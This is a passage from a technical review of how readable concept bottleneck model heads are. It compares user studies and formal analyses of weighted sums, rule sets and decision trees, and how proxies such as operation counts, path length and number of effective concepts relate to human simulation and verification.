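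For a tree, each test adds three operations. The program looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended and makes the comparison. In their examples, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32, which fits the formula

operations = 3 × path length + 2.

Among trees, the operation count is therefore path length in different units. For a linear model, the count is the same for every example and grows with the number of input features.

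Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online to test the proxy. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability) and a small neural network. The models used two to five numerical inputs with no real-world meaning. Participants first worked out the model's yes/no output for one set of input values. They then said what the output would be after a small change to that set, without space to redo the calculation. The analysis covers the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Someone guessing would have about a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

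| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The figures for logistic regression are low, considering how much help participants had. The worksheet had a blank for each product and for the total, and included instructions for doing the last step with a search engine. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, only about 27% worked it out. None of these models had more than five weights, the level Srivastava and colleagues chose for NEC so that users could easily inspect a decision. A model can therefore meet that level and still be hard for people to calculate with.

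However, the numbers were awkward. One printed example has inputs such as −218 and weights such as −0.26. This resembles a head with standardized concept scores more than one with yes/no concepts, where the reader only has to add the weights of the concepts that are present.

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with the operation count only for trees, although the abstract reports the fall as a general result. Slack and colleagues saw no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, perhaps because the counts for these models covered a narrow range or because some participants did not understand the task.

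The operation count is also a flawed proxy because a program can include steps a person doesn't need. The last step of the worksheet turns the total into a probability with an exponential function, and the answer is "yes" if the probability is at least 0.5. This happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so a reader who knows this can skip the hardest part of the calculation. The printed example includes a line for multiplying an input by a weight of 0. Operations also vary in difficulty, yet looking up a value and multiplying −220 by −0.09 each count as one arithmetic operation.

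The count still shows how much work a whole decision takes. With five weights and a constant, one class score takes five multiplications and five additions. A head for 200 bird species with an NEC of 5 therefore needs 2,000 operations for the scores and 199 comparisons to find the highest. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than 100 operations, but only their largest neural networks were in that range, so the difficulty could have come from the type of model. Even a head with ten classes and an NEC of 5 needs 109 operations by this count.

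### Five features from a sparse or a dense head

When a head has hundreds of classes, readers usually see only a few of its weights. Wong and colleagues used image classifiers trained on ImageNet to test how much people can infer from such a selection.

In each task, participants saw five features that the head used for one class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. The features had no names, so pictures represented them, including artificial images generated to activate each feature as strongly as possible. Participants then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the hidden class.

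Wong and colleagues used 1,000 tasks for the sparse head and 1,000 for the dense one, and assigned five people to each task. They combined the five answers by majority vote, weighted by how confident each person was.

| Correct photograph | Dense head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Belongs to the hidden class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

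Guessing would give 33.33%, so the features from the dense head were almost useless to participants. The last row shows that, with the sparse head, participants also did well when the photograph the model ranked highest showed something other than the kind of object the features suggested. The averages imply that this happened in about six out of ten tasks. Participants were therefore inferring something about the model, including its mistakes, and not simply recognizing the kind of object.

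Both lists had five features, so the result is not evidence that people find short lists easier to read than long ones. The lists differed in how much of the head they covered. The sparse ImageNet heads in the paper use about 20 to 40 features per class, so five is between an eighth and a quarter of them, while the dense heads use 2,048. The experiment is best seen as a human counterpart to the truncation tests, in which dense heads often lost much of their accuracy when only their top features were kept.

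The 63% also comes from majority votes, which are usually more accurate than the average voter, so one person would probably score lower. The task was easier than simulating a full decision, because participants ranked photographs for only one class and didn't have to compare it with other classes.

### Checking for 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a situation closer to that of someone using a concept head. They trained logistic regressions to imitate a scene classifier, using yes/no labels for concepts such as "wall", "sky" and "person". These regressions have the same form as a linear head, but they describe a separate model.

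The 125 participants saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see. As they ticked, the interface multiplied and added the weights and displayed the resulting scores for four scene classes. Participants then guessed which class the model would predict. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of the concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognized | Output predicted correctly |
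|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognized" is recall, the share of the concepts present in a photograph that participants ticked. Ticking absent concepts doesn't lower the score.

Recall fell as the list grew, perhaps partly because participants rushed. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. The longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. One 32-concept list includes "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are easier to miss than a wall or the sky. The experiment can't separate the effect of list length from the effect of concept difficulty.

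For the concept groups, the last column is a narrower measure than a simulation result. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the class with the highest score according to the boxes that participants ticked, rather than the class that participants chose. They included only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the correct class. Every error in these three rows therefore comes from ticking the wrong concepts, and none from misreading or miscalculating the weights.

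This accuracy stayed the same while recall fell by 15 percentage points. One likely reason is that the added concepts have small weights, so missing them rarely changes which class scores highest. In one printed example with 32 concepts, the weights for a single class range in size from 2.73 down to 0.07.

The groups were also small, with 25 participants in each except the 32-concept group, which had 50. Participants in that group saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set took too long. The paper reports standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points. If these describe differences between participants, the margin of error for the comparison between 8 and 32 concepts is about 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a substantial decline. For the same reason, chance could easily produce the 4.8-point lead that 8 concepts had over example photographs.

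The paper is best known for its recommended limit of 32 concepts, but this limit is based mainly on participants' stated preferences. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations of each size matched the model, and chose one of five sizes. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the smallest option, 4. Nearly three-quarters therefore preferred 16 or fewer, so the same answers could have supported a stricter limit. The choice also depended on the chart, and more people might have chosen 64 if explanations had kept matching the model much more often beyond 32 concepts.

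People's preferences are weak evidence of how useful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them simulate the model.

The limit also differs from NEC because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the concepts in use across all four classes. In their practice example, one class uses eight concepts and another uses two. The bird model that De Santis, Tong and colleagues trained to an NEC of 5 uses 253 concepts in total, far above the recommended limit. This total is the better proxy for someone who has to check the concepts personally, because each concept is one more thing to look for.

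### Following the model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output might also be better at deciding when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this using the price estimates participants gave after seeing the model's prediction.

On the ten ordinary apartments, relying on the model was a good idea. Participants who had one were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, depending on the version, and those without one by $331,000. The model itself was off by only about $180,000, so most people would have done better to copy it. These are the average differences between participants' estimates and the model's predictions:

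| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $155,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features | $164,000 | $151,000 |

The researchers expected people to follow the model with two visible weights more closely than the one with eight hidden weights, but found no significant difference. The number of features had no significant effect overall either (p = 0.14, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect).

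A third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured reliance in another way. Participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The weight of advice is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The number of features again made no significant difference (p = 0.15).

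The last two apartments in these experiments tested whether people notice mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. Because the models add $350,000 for each bathroom, they predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high. These were participants' average estimates in the first experiment:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
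| Two features | $1.48 million | $1.36 million |
| Eight features | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |

People who saw the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction, although the bathroom weight that caused it was among them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite. Participants who saw the weights also made larger errors on the other apartment, a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom unit that the models overpriced by $450,000 to $540,000. The second experiment confirmed both results. The third found no such disadvantage, perhaps because participants had looked at each apartment and estimated its price before they saw a model.

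The researchers propose that visible weights overload people with information, so they fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 participants, who all used the two-feature model. Half saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the average estimates for the same invented apartment were $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, both averages were $1.27 million.

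The warning works, and a designer could easily add one to a concept model. But "overload" seems an unlikely explanation when participants saw only two weights and a constant. If the amount of detail were the problem, eight visible weights should also have been worse than two, but in the first two experiments they were better. The researchers suggest that anchoring contributed to those results, because participants who could simulate the two-feature model well had already written down a guess that was too high. The fourth experiment removed that step but did not include the eight-feature model, so it doesn't show whether more weights cause more overload. Alternatively, seeing the calculation may make a prediction look justified.

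For the invented apartment, the effect of the number of features on how far participants departed from the model varied between experiments. The statistical tables in the appendix show no significant effect in the first experiment (p = 0.29), a borderline effect in the second (p = 0.045) and a clear one in the third (p = 0.001). In the first two experiments, estimates were closer to the mistaken prediction with two features than with eight, so a smaller model may make mistakes slightly harder to catch. This is surprising, because the two-feature model ignores the number of bedrooms, which alone is a good reason to distrust it here.

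*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a study from Cardiff University, looked at similar outcomes with real concept bottleneck models. Twelve skin specialists each diagnosed ten photographs with a model's help. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The blackjack players were in eight groups, four with a model that was 99% accurate and four with one that was 81% accurate. Some groups saw only the suggested move, and others also saw the predicted concepts, such as the player's card total. Some could change the concepts with sliders, and some of these also saw heat maps of the image.

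Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly increase accuracy. People who could change the concepts were about as accurate as those who could only see them. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders for changing the concepts used them, and 29 of their 243 changes altered the model's suggestion.

The heads in this study were two-layer neural networks, and the interface showed concepts, not weights, so the study doesn't test any weight count. The results also show why agreement with a model is a poor measure of success. The study uses agreement as a sign of trust, but the skin model was right on only 70% of the photographs the specialists saw, so a specialist who always agreed with it would have been wrong on the other 30%.

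### Which outcomes follow the number of weights

The time people take is the measure that most reliably increases with the size of the calculation. It rose with the number of operations and the number of concepts, although four times as many concepts took only 2.7 times as long. Recall of concepts also fell, but only one small study measured it, and harder concepts may explain part of the decline.

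Whether extra weights make simulation harder seems to depend on who does the arithmetic. When people worked out apartment prices themselves, going from two visible weights to eight doubled the error. With a worksheet, accuracy on linear models showed no clear trend between two and five inputs. When a program did the sums, accuracy stayed about the same from 8 to 32 concepts. A display that calculates the scores might therefore help readers as much as a sparser head does. However, good results with such a display would not show that people can read the head, because the program would be doing the simulation.

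The number of weights had no detectable effect on how closely people followed a model. The evidence on catching mistakes is weak and, if anything, favors the larger model. A low NEC reasonably supports the claim that each class score takes less time to work out and is probably easier to simulate by hand, but these experiments don't support the claim that people will make better decisions with the head or notice when it is wrong.

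They also don't help a designer choose between an NEC of 5, 10 or 30. That would require an experiment with several heads from the same regularization path, in which readers get the concept scores and have to work out which of many classes each head predicts.

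## Tests with people on rules and trees

Following a rule set or a tree means finding the right line, checking its conditions and remembering the results. Researchers have studied how people do this in more detail than how they read weighted sums, and in several experiments they changed one property of a rule set or tree at a time. However, they gave participants the inputs as plain facts, not as concept scores that a model had predicted from an image.

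### Meals and medicines for aliens

Lage and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, which were about imaginary aliens. They wrote the rule sets by hand to resemble ones a program might learn. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding while the weather is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Half the experiments were about food and half about medicine, which was meant to feel riskier. The rules had the same structure in both.

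Participants did simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks. For simulation, they ticked foods or drugs that would satisfy the alien. Each domain had three experiments:

- The first varied the size of the rule set, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output.
- The second varied the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks. A chunk is a combination of inputs that recurs in the rule set. It either had a name and a line of its own that defined it, or the rules spelled it out each time.
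- The third varied how often each input condition appeared (2 to 5 times) in a set of six lines.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 367, excluding the rest mainly because they failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the tasks. This table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time for correct answers and on how hard participants found the explanation to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ranges cover the two domains.

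| Change | Response time | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 to 1.2 seconds | +0.05 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 to 2.4 seconds | +0.12 |
| One more intermediate concept | +5.9 to 6.0 seconds | +0.18 to 0.25 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −7.9 to 13 seconds | −0.12 to 0.23 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 to 1.9 seconds | +0.06 to 0.07 |

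Both effects of intermediate concepts on response time were statistically significant in both domains. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one domain, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The difficulty ratings mostly followed the response times. Lage and colleagues point out that pay may partly explain this, because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

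None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people dealt with harder rule sets by taking longer. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when participants had to hurry. A rule set that takes a few seconds longer per decision may therefore lead to more mistakes when readers are short of time.

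Simulation was the fastest task. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. People also made more mistakes on counterfactual questions. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth of the odds for simulation.

Surprisingly, people needed more time to check an answer than to produce one. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants first worked out the answer themselves and then compared it with the recommendation. The simulation questions may also have been easier because any meal or treatment that satisfied the alien was correct, so participants could pick the simplest option. Readers of a concept head would not have this advantage because it outputs a single label.

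### Why new concepts cost more than repetition

An intermediate concept can reduce the three sparrow rules to two. Suppose a designer defines "warm coloring" as a warm eyebrow or a warm chest. The bird is then a Le Conte's sparrow if it has warm coloring and no stripes, or if it has a warm eyebrow and a warm chest. The reader has fewer rules to read, but first has to work out from the definition whether a bird has warm coloring, remember the result, and then find where the rules use it.

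Repeating a condition adds less work for the reader than introducing a new one. If "no stripes" appears in two rules instead of one, the reader has another line to read but no new fact to check.

The design of the experiments probably made this difference larger. Lage and colleagues made every intermediate concept necessary for the answer, so each new one added a required step. A repeated condition only added lines that participants could look at and reject. In a real rule set, an intermediate concept that is irrelevant to most inputs would probably add less work.

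The researchers expected names to help, but participants were faster when the rules spelled out the combination, as in "(warm eyebrow or warm chest) and no stripes". One long line may be easier to use than two short ones in different places. The names were also arbitrary. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier study by the same group, for example, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. A name that reminds readers of its definition might work better, but Lage and colleagues leave this question open.

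The earlier study tested only verification, with 452 people in the analysis. An extra intermediate concept again added more time (4.6 to 8.4 seconds) than an extra repetition (2.1 to 2.4 seconds). An extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study. One intermediate concept therefore took as long as about two lines in the earlier study and five or six in the later one. The order of the effects seems fairly reliable, but their relative size does not, so no fixed formula that adds up lines and concepts would fit both studies.

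The number of rules is a worse measure of readability, at least for this kind of change. When the designer introduces "warm coloring", the number falls from three to two, although the experiments suggest that reading would take longer.

### Sets, lists, tables and trees

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared unordered rule sets with ordered lists in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people described the models' decision boundaries faster and more accurately with the unordered sets.

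*No silver bullet*, a paper on why interpretable models still need explanations, gives an example of the problem with lists. Its list uses five yes/no features and has five rules plus a default. If all five features are present, the third rule, which has five conditions, decides the label. But the first two features are sufficient for this label, because if any of the other three is absent, one of three other rules gives the same label. To notice this, a reader has to combine four rules.

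In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) tested five rule-learning methods on students in a machine learning class. Of the 70 students who got the survey, 66 passed a screening question. Each student saw one model from each method, trained to predict credit card defaults, and used each model to classify two cases. The students were least accurate with Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, the only method whose rules Wang describes as ordered.

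The number of conditions would not have predicted this result. The ordered lists averaged 15 conditions, and three of the other four methods had more. Students were still more accurate with one of those three, Classification Based on Associations, which had 35, than with the ordered lists. Response time matched the number of conditions better, since students took longest with the two methods that had the most.

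The evidence against ordered lists is still weak. The models differed in their features and content as well as their order, and each student answered only two questions per method. Wang also designed the method that did best, MARS, whose models had only ten conditions. That count makes the models look simpler than they are, because a condition in MARS can contain several values. "California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon" and "married or divorced" count as two conditions, but a method that allows one value per condition would need eight rules to cover the same combinations.

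Other studies have compared rules with tables and trees. In a decision table, each row or column gives a combination of conditions and its label. In a "single-hit" table, exactly one combination applies to each case. The sparrow tree's six paths could become the six rows of a single-hit table. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, asked business students to classify cases, check statements about a model and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, single-hit tables did best, but none of the students had used any of the formats before.

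Older studies found different results. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, describe one in which trees worked better than tables for simulating investment strategies, and another in which if-then-else text did better than both when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. That text is an ordered list, the form that did badly in the comparisons with unordered rules. No format has done best on every task, so the fact that a head is a tree or a rule set doesn't by itself support a general claim that it is readable.

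### Path length for one decision, leaves for the whole tree

Piltaver and colleagues tested only trees and varied their shape. Their 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. They chose this subject because everyone knows it. Of the 69 people who answered the classification questions, 52 finished the whole 98-question survey.

Piltaver and colleagues found that the most influential property was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. For classifying one animal, this is the path length. They compared classification questions of different depths in trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches per test. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated it significantly harder in 16. The number of leaves also mattered, but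 less consistently, and hardly at all for questions answerable near the top of the tree.

When participants rated how comprehensible whole trees were, the number of leaves best predicted their ratings. Its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for depth. These figures come from only 11 small trees, none of which participants rated as difficult on average. Still, they fit the distinction between reading one decision, for which path length is the better proxy, and reading the whole head, for which the number of leaves is better.

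Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure that adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to each leaf. Weighting each leaf by the share of examples that reach it gives a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. In a tree where every test has two outcomes, this weighted measure is twice the average path length, which Wu and colleagues penalize in tree regularization. The weighted measure did slightly worse than counting leaves, but unlike a leaf count, it reflects how often people would use each path.

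How well people did depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Find what would have to change for an animal to get another class | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% |

An example of the last task is discovering from the tree that a few birds can't fly. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students got 64%, although both groups made few mistakes when classifying. A simulation test with a small tree can therefore make it look as if people understand the tree well, even if many of them would miss a surprising pattern in it. Someone who inspects a concept head for faults is looking for such patterns.

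Participants were also slower and less accurate when the statement they had to check was negated, and negation had a larger effect than depth, leaves or branches. The negation was in the question, not in the tree, but Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negated statements in models too. If they are right, the formula that Barbiero and colleagues extracted for the Least Flycatcher is harder to use than a formula of the same length without negations, because eight of its ten conditions are negated.

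### Letting response times choose the tree

If the best proxy depends on the task, a designer could skip proxies and measure people directly. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) tried this with decision trees in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They trained hundreds of trees on each dataset and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. They then timed people as they simulated one tree on several inputs. A statistical model used these times to estimate response times for untested trees, based on their similarity to the tested ones. The researchers next tested a tree that people were likely to simulate quickly or whose response time was still very uncertain. The process ran for ten rounds.

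One dataset was about whether mushrooms are poisonous, and the other was about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell on both as the search went on. The team also computed four proxies for each tree it tested: average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features in the whole tree. The search did not use these proxies, but it ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for mushrooms, and the fewest features for incomes.

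The best proxy therefore differed between two datasets even though the model type, task and display were the same. The display may have contributed to the result for incomes. It listed the value of every feature in the tree, so a tree with fewer features gave people a shorter list to search.

The evidence comes from only one search per dataset and a small group of machine learning researchers, so the difference could be partly due to chance. An earlier pilot with online workers failed because response times varied too much between people. Practice can't explain the gains, because one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster, much less than the differences between trees.

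In simulations without people, Lage, Ross and colleagues treated one proxy as the truth and chose the best model according to another. The best model by the first proxy sometimes ranked very low by the second. Computing the right proxy on a small sample of inputs often worked better than computing the wrong one on all of them. This is a good argument for small user studies, even if their results are noisy.

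### The same rules in a different layout

Proxies computed from the head also don't measure how a designer displays it. Yuan and colleagues showed 18 rules about the risk of an invented disease to four groups of people (303 after exclusions). Each rule had up to three conditions on eight features. One group saw ordinary text, with each rule's conditions one after another. The other three groups saw a table with one column per feature, so that conditions on the same feature were aligned. These tables showed the conditions as text, as small colored graphics or as both.

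With ordinary text, participants needed a little over 40 seconds to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a partly described patient. With alignment, they were 18 to 19 seconds faster, whether or not graphics were added. In the reverse task, they started from a prediction and looked for the most common value of a feature. They were about 7 seconds faster with alignment alone and about 11 seconds faster with alignment and graphics. Accuracy hardly differed between the formats.

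All four groups had the same rules, so the number of rules and conditions was the same for each group. The time that alignment saved on the first task was still about as large as the effect of going from five intermediate concepts to one or two in the alien experiments. Two papers could therefore report the same number of conditions for heads that take very different amounts of time to read.

However, both tasks involved comparing many rules, and columns help most with comparisons. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that aligning conditions in columns can make a single rule harder to read, because its conditions may be far apart. A table with eight columns also fits on a screen, but one with a column for each of 112 bird attributes does not unless the designer leaves out the concepts that a group of rules doesn't use.

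Piltaver and colleagues also had participants compare two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3. The average preference for a graphical tree over an indented text version of the same tree was 2.31. The average was 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10, and 1.54 for meaningful feature and class names over meaningless ones. These scores are opinions, and participants had been using the graphical style throughout the survey, so familiarity may explain some of the preference for it.

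### Convincing rules and usable rules

People may also prefer explanations that are harder to use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates two properties that are often both called "interpretability". A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that always predicts the most common label is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would find it a satisfying explanation.

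Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people in four domains. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the domains they preferred longer ones. The researchers relate this to known biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. A rule that identifies a seabird by its hooked bill, webbed feet and gray back may sound better supported than one that mentions only the bill and feet, even if the gray back makes no difference.

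This is compatible with the alien experiments, in which longer rule sets took more time and participants rated them as harder. Those participants rated ease of use just after using a rule set, and had no prior knowledge that could make a rule convincing, whereas Fürnkranz and colleagues measured acceptance. A redundant condition of the kind that Izza and colleagues found in decision trees could make an explanation more convincing but also more work to check.

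In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants consistently preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The researchers caution that this result reflects only preference, and that further work is needed to determine whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

Prior knowledge can also distort tests of use. In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues found that people could answer questions about diabetes rules by intuition, with little attention to the rules. They therefore replaced features such as age and body mass index with the names of minerals. A study of a bird or skin-cancer head would have the same problem, because an expert may predict the head's output correctly from knowledge of birds or skin. The test should therefore include cases where the head's rules and expert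 knowledge lead to different answers.

### From given facts to concept scores

These results are only indirect evidence about concept bottleneck models, because none of the tasks used concept scores that a model had learned to predict from images. An alien was either coughing or not, and the participant always worked from the same facts as the rules. In a concept bottleneck model, the scores can be wrong or uncertain.

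Errors of this kind could make long rules worse than the experiments suggest. Suppose a reader judges the concepts correctly from a photograph, while the model's first stage gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The reader and the model would agree on every condition in about 86% of cases for a three-condition rule, but only about 60% for a ten-condition rule. Not every disagreement changes the label, but even a reader who follows the rules perfectly would be less accurate, as well as slower, with longer ones.

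Showing the predicted concepts as "present" or "absent" would avoid this problem for simulation if the head also uses yes/no values. The reader's task would then be close to the ones in these experiments, so searching for lines and looking up definitions should make it harder here too. If the head uses the raw scores, a tree may test one concept at several thresholds, and none of these studies measured how well people handle that.

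The models were also much smaller than many concept heads. The credit and disease rules had two possible predictions, and the animal trees had at most seven classes. Someone simulating separate formulas for 200 bird species may have to search through hundreds of rules and decide what happens when two species' formulas apply. The extra time per line in the alien experiments was measured on sets of at most ten lines and varied threefold between two similar studies, so multiplying it by several hundred would not give a reliable estimate.

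## Formal and automated tests of simulation and verification

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have looked for tests that need no participants. Some have defined simulation and verification mathematically and worked out how many steps each takes. Others have given explanations to a language model and measured how well it predicts the explained model's outputs.

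### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition of interpretability that they call inference equivariance. It compares two ways of getting from an input to a conclusion. In the first, the model computes its output, and someone translates the output into human terms. In the second, someone translates the input into human terms, and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if the two results are the same for every input x:

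τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Here m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation, for example from "concept 2 = 1" to "the digit is red".

In the paper's example, the two concepts are "one" and "red", and the model predicts whether the digit is even. Suppose every picture shows a 0 or a 1, and we compare the model with two users. User A thinks a digit is even unless it is a one. User B thinks it is even unless it is a one that isn't red.

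| One? | Red? | Model | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | even | even | even |
| no | yes | even | even | even |
| yes | no | odd | odd | odd |
| yes | yes | odd | odd | even |

The paper's table has only the first three rows, and both users match the model on those. Only user A also matches it on the fourth row, which shows that only user A has understood the model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so the model would still be partly interpretable to user B, who matches it on three of the four rows. Like fidelity, this share measures agreement with the model, but for a person's predictions instead of those of the extracted rules.

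The result also depends on the translation. If someone labels the first concept "zero" by mistake, user A gets all four rows wrong, although neither the head nor user A's reasoning has changed.

A weakness of the definition is that user A can pass the test without looking at the head. The definition requires only that the user's answers match the model's, so anyone who knows that 0 is even and 1 is odd passes.

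In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) still consider it essential that users can predict the outputs, but no longer consider it sufficient. They add three conditions: the model should keep only the information that matters for the task, its concepts should mean the same to the model and the user, and the user should be able to reason with its form. They illustrate the last condition with a head that favors "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts behaves this way, so the head isn't interpretable to a student who can only think in weighted sums and therefore can't reproduce it. It is interpretable to a researcher who can reproduce it because they also know functions with a bend in them.

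They conclude that users can predict a model's results if its form is compatible with their way of thinking. This seems too optimistic, because people can know what a weighted sum is and still get the arithmetic wrong. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, many participants failed to calculate one even with a worksheet to guide them.

### Checking every row

A head with K yes/no concepts has a truth table with 2^K rows, so five concepts give 32 rows and twenty give 1,048,576. Someone who checked one row per second without a break would need about 12 days to check the table for twenty. The 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used give about 5 × 10³³ rows. Checking a sample of rows is faster, but it can miss a misunderstanding like user B's.

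(Both papers on inference equivariance also give the example of an image with 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, whose table would supposedly have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. It would have about 10³⁰, far fewer than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, but still too many to check.)

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* includes a theorem on when fewer steps are enough. For a model with D input features, such as pixels, a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if there is a set of K concepts, with K smaller than D, that meets three conditions:

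- The concepts preserve the information in the input that is relevant to the label.
- Someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the label from the other input features.
- The translation is sound for every concept and for the label, meaning that the translated name applies to the same objects as the original.

The user can then check a table of concepts instead of a table of pixels. With K yes/no concepts, the table has at most 2^K rows. For an image with 1,024 black-or-white pixels and ten such concepts, the table shrinks from 2^1024 rows to at most 1,024.

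This is a good argument for a concept bottleneck, but it doesn't make the head easier to check, because each additional concept still doubles the number of rows. Real models may also violate the assumptions. If a head uses the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the label depends on more than the yes/no concepts in the table. The theorem assumes concepts with whole-number values, so it doesn't cover heads that take unbounded scores.

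The "only if" part is also too strong, since its proof assumes that the user checks the table row by row. Someone who can see how a head works may be able to check many rows at once. The seabird tree from the section on rules and trees has 16 rows but seven paths, so a reader can check it in seven steps.

The paper suggests two ways to shrink the table further. One is sparsity. If a head has twenty concepts but uses only five, its table needs only 32 rows. The other is to build the head from smaller parts. Suppose twenty concepts form four groups of five, each group produces one yes/no result, and a final step combines the four results. The tables for the parts then have 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 rows in total, instead of more than a million. In the alien experiments, however, such intermediate results slowed people down, so a smaller table is not always faster to read.

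The label still depends on nearly every concept in use, which limits how much a low NEC helps. Even at an NEC of 5, comparing just two classes can involve ten concepts, which requires a table of 1,024 rows.

### How hard the questions are for a computer

A program can often verify a property without going through a truth table. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the difficulty of such questions as a measure of interpretability. In their framework, one type of model is more interpretable than another with respect to a question if answering the question is in a lower complexity class. They consider models with yes/no inputs and two possible outputs:

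| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that flips the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of this input's features that settles the output? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of features settle the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
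| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a positive output? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

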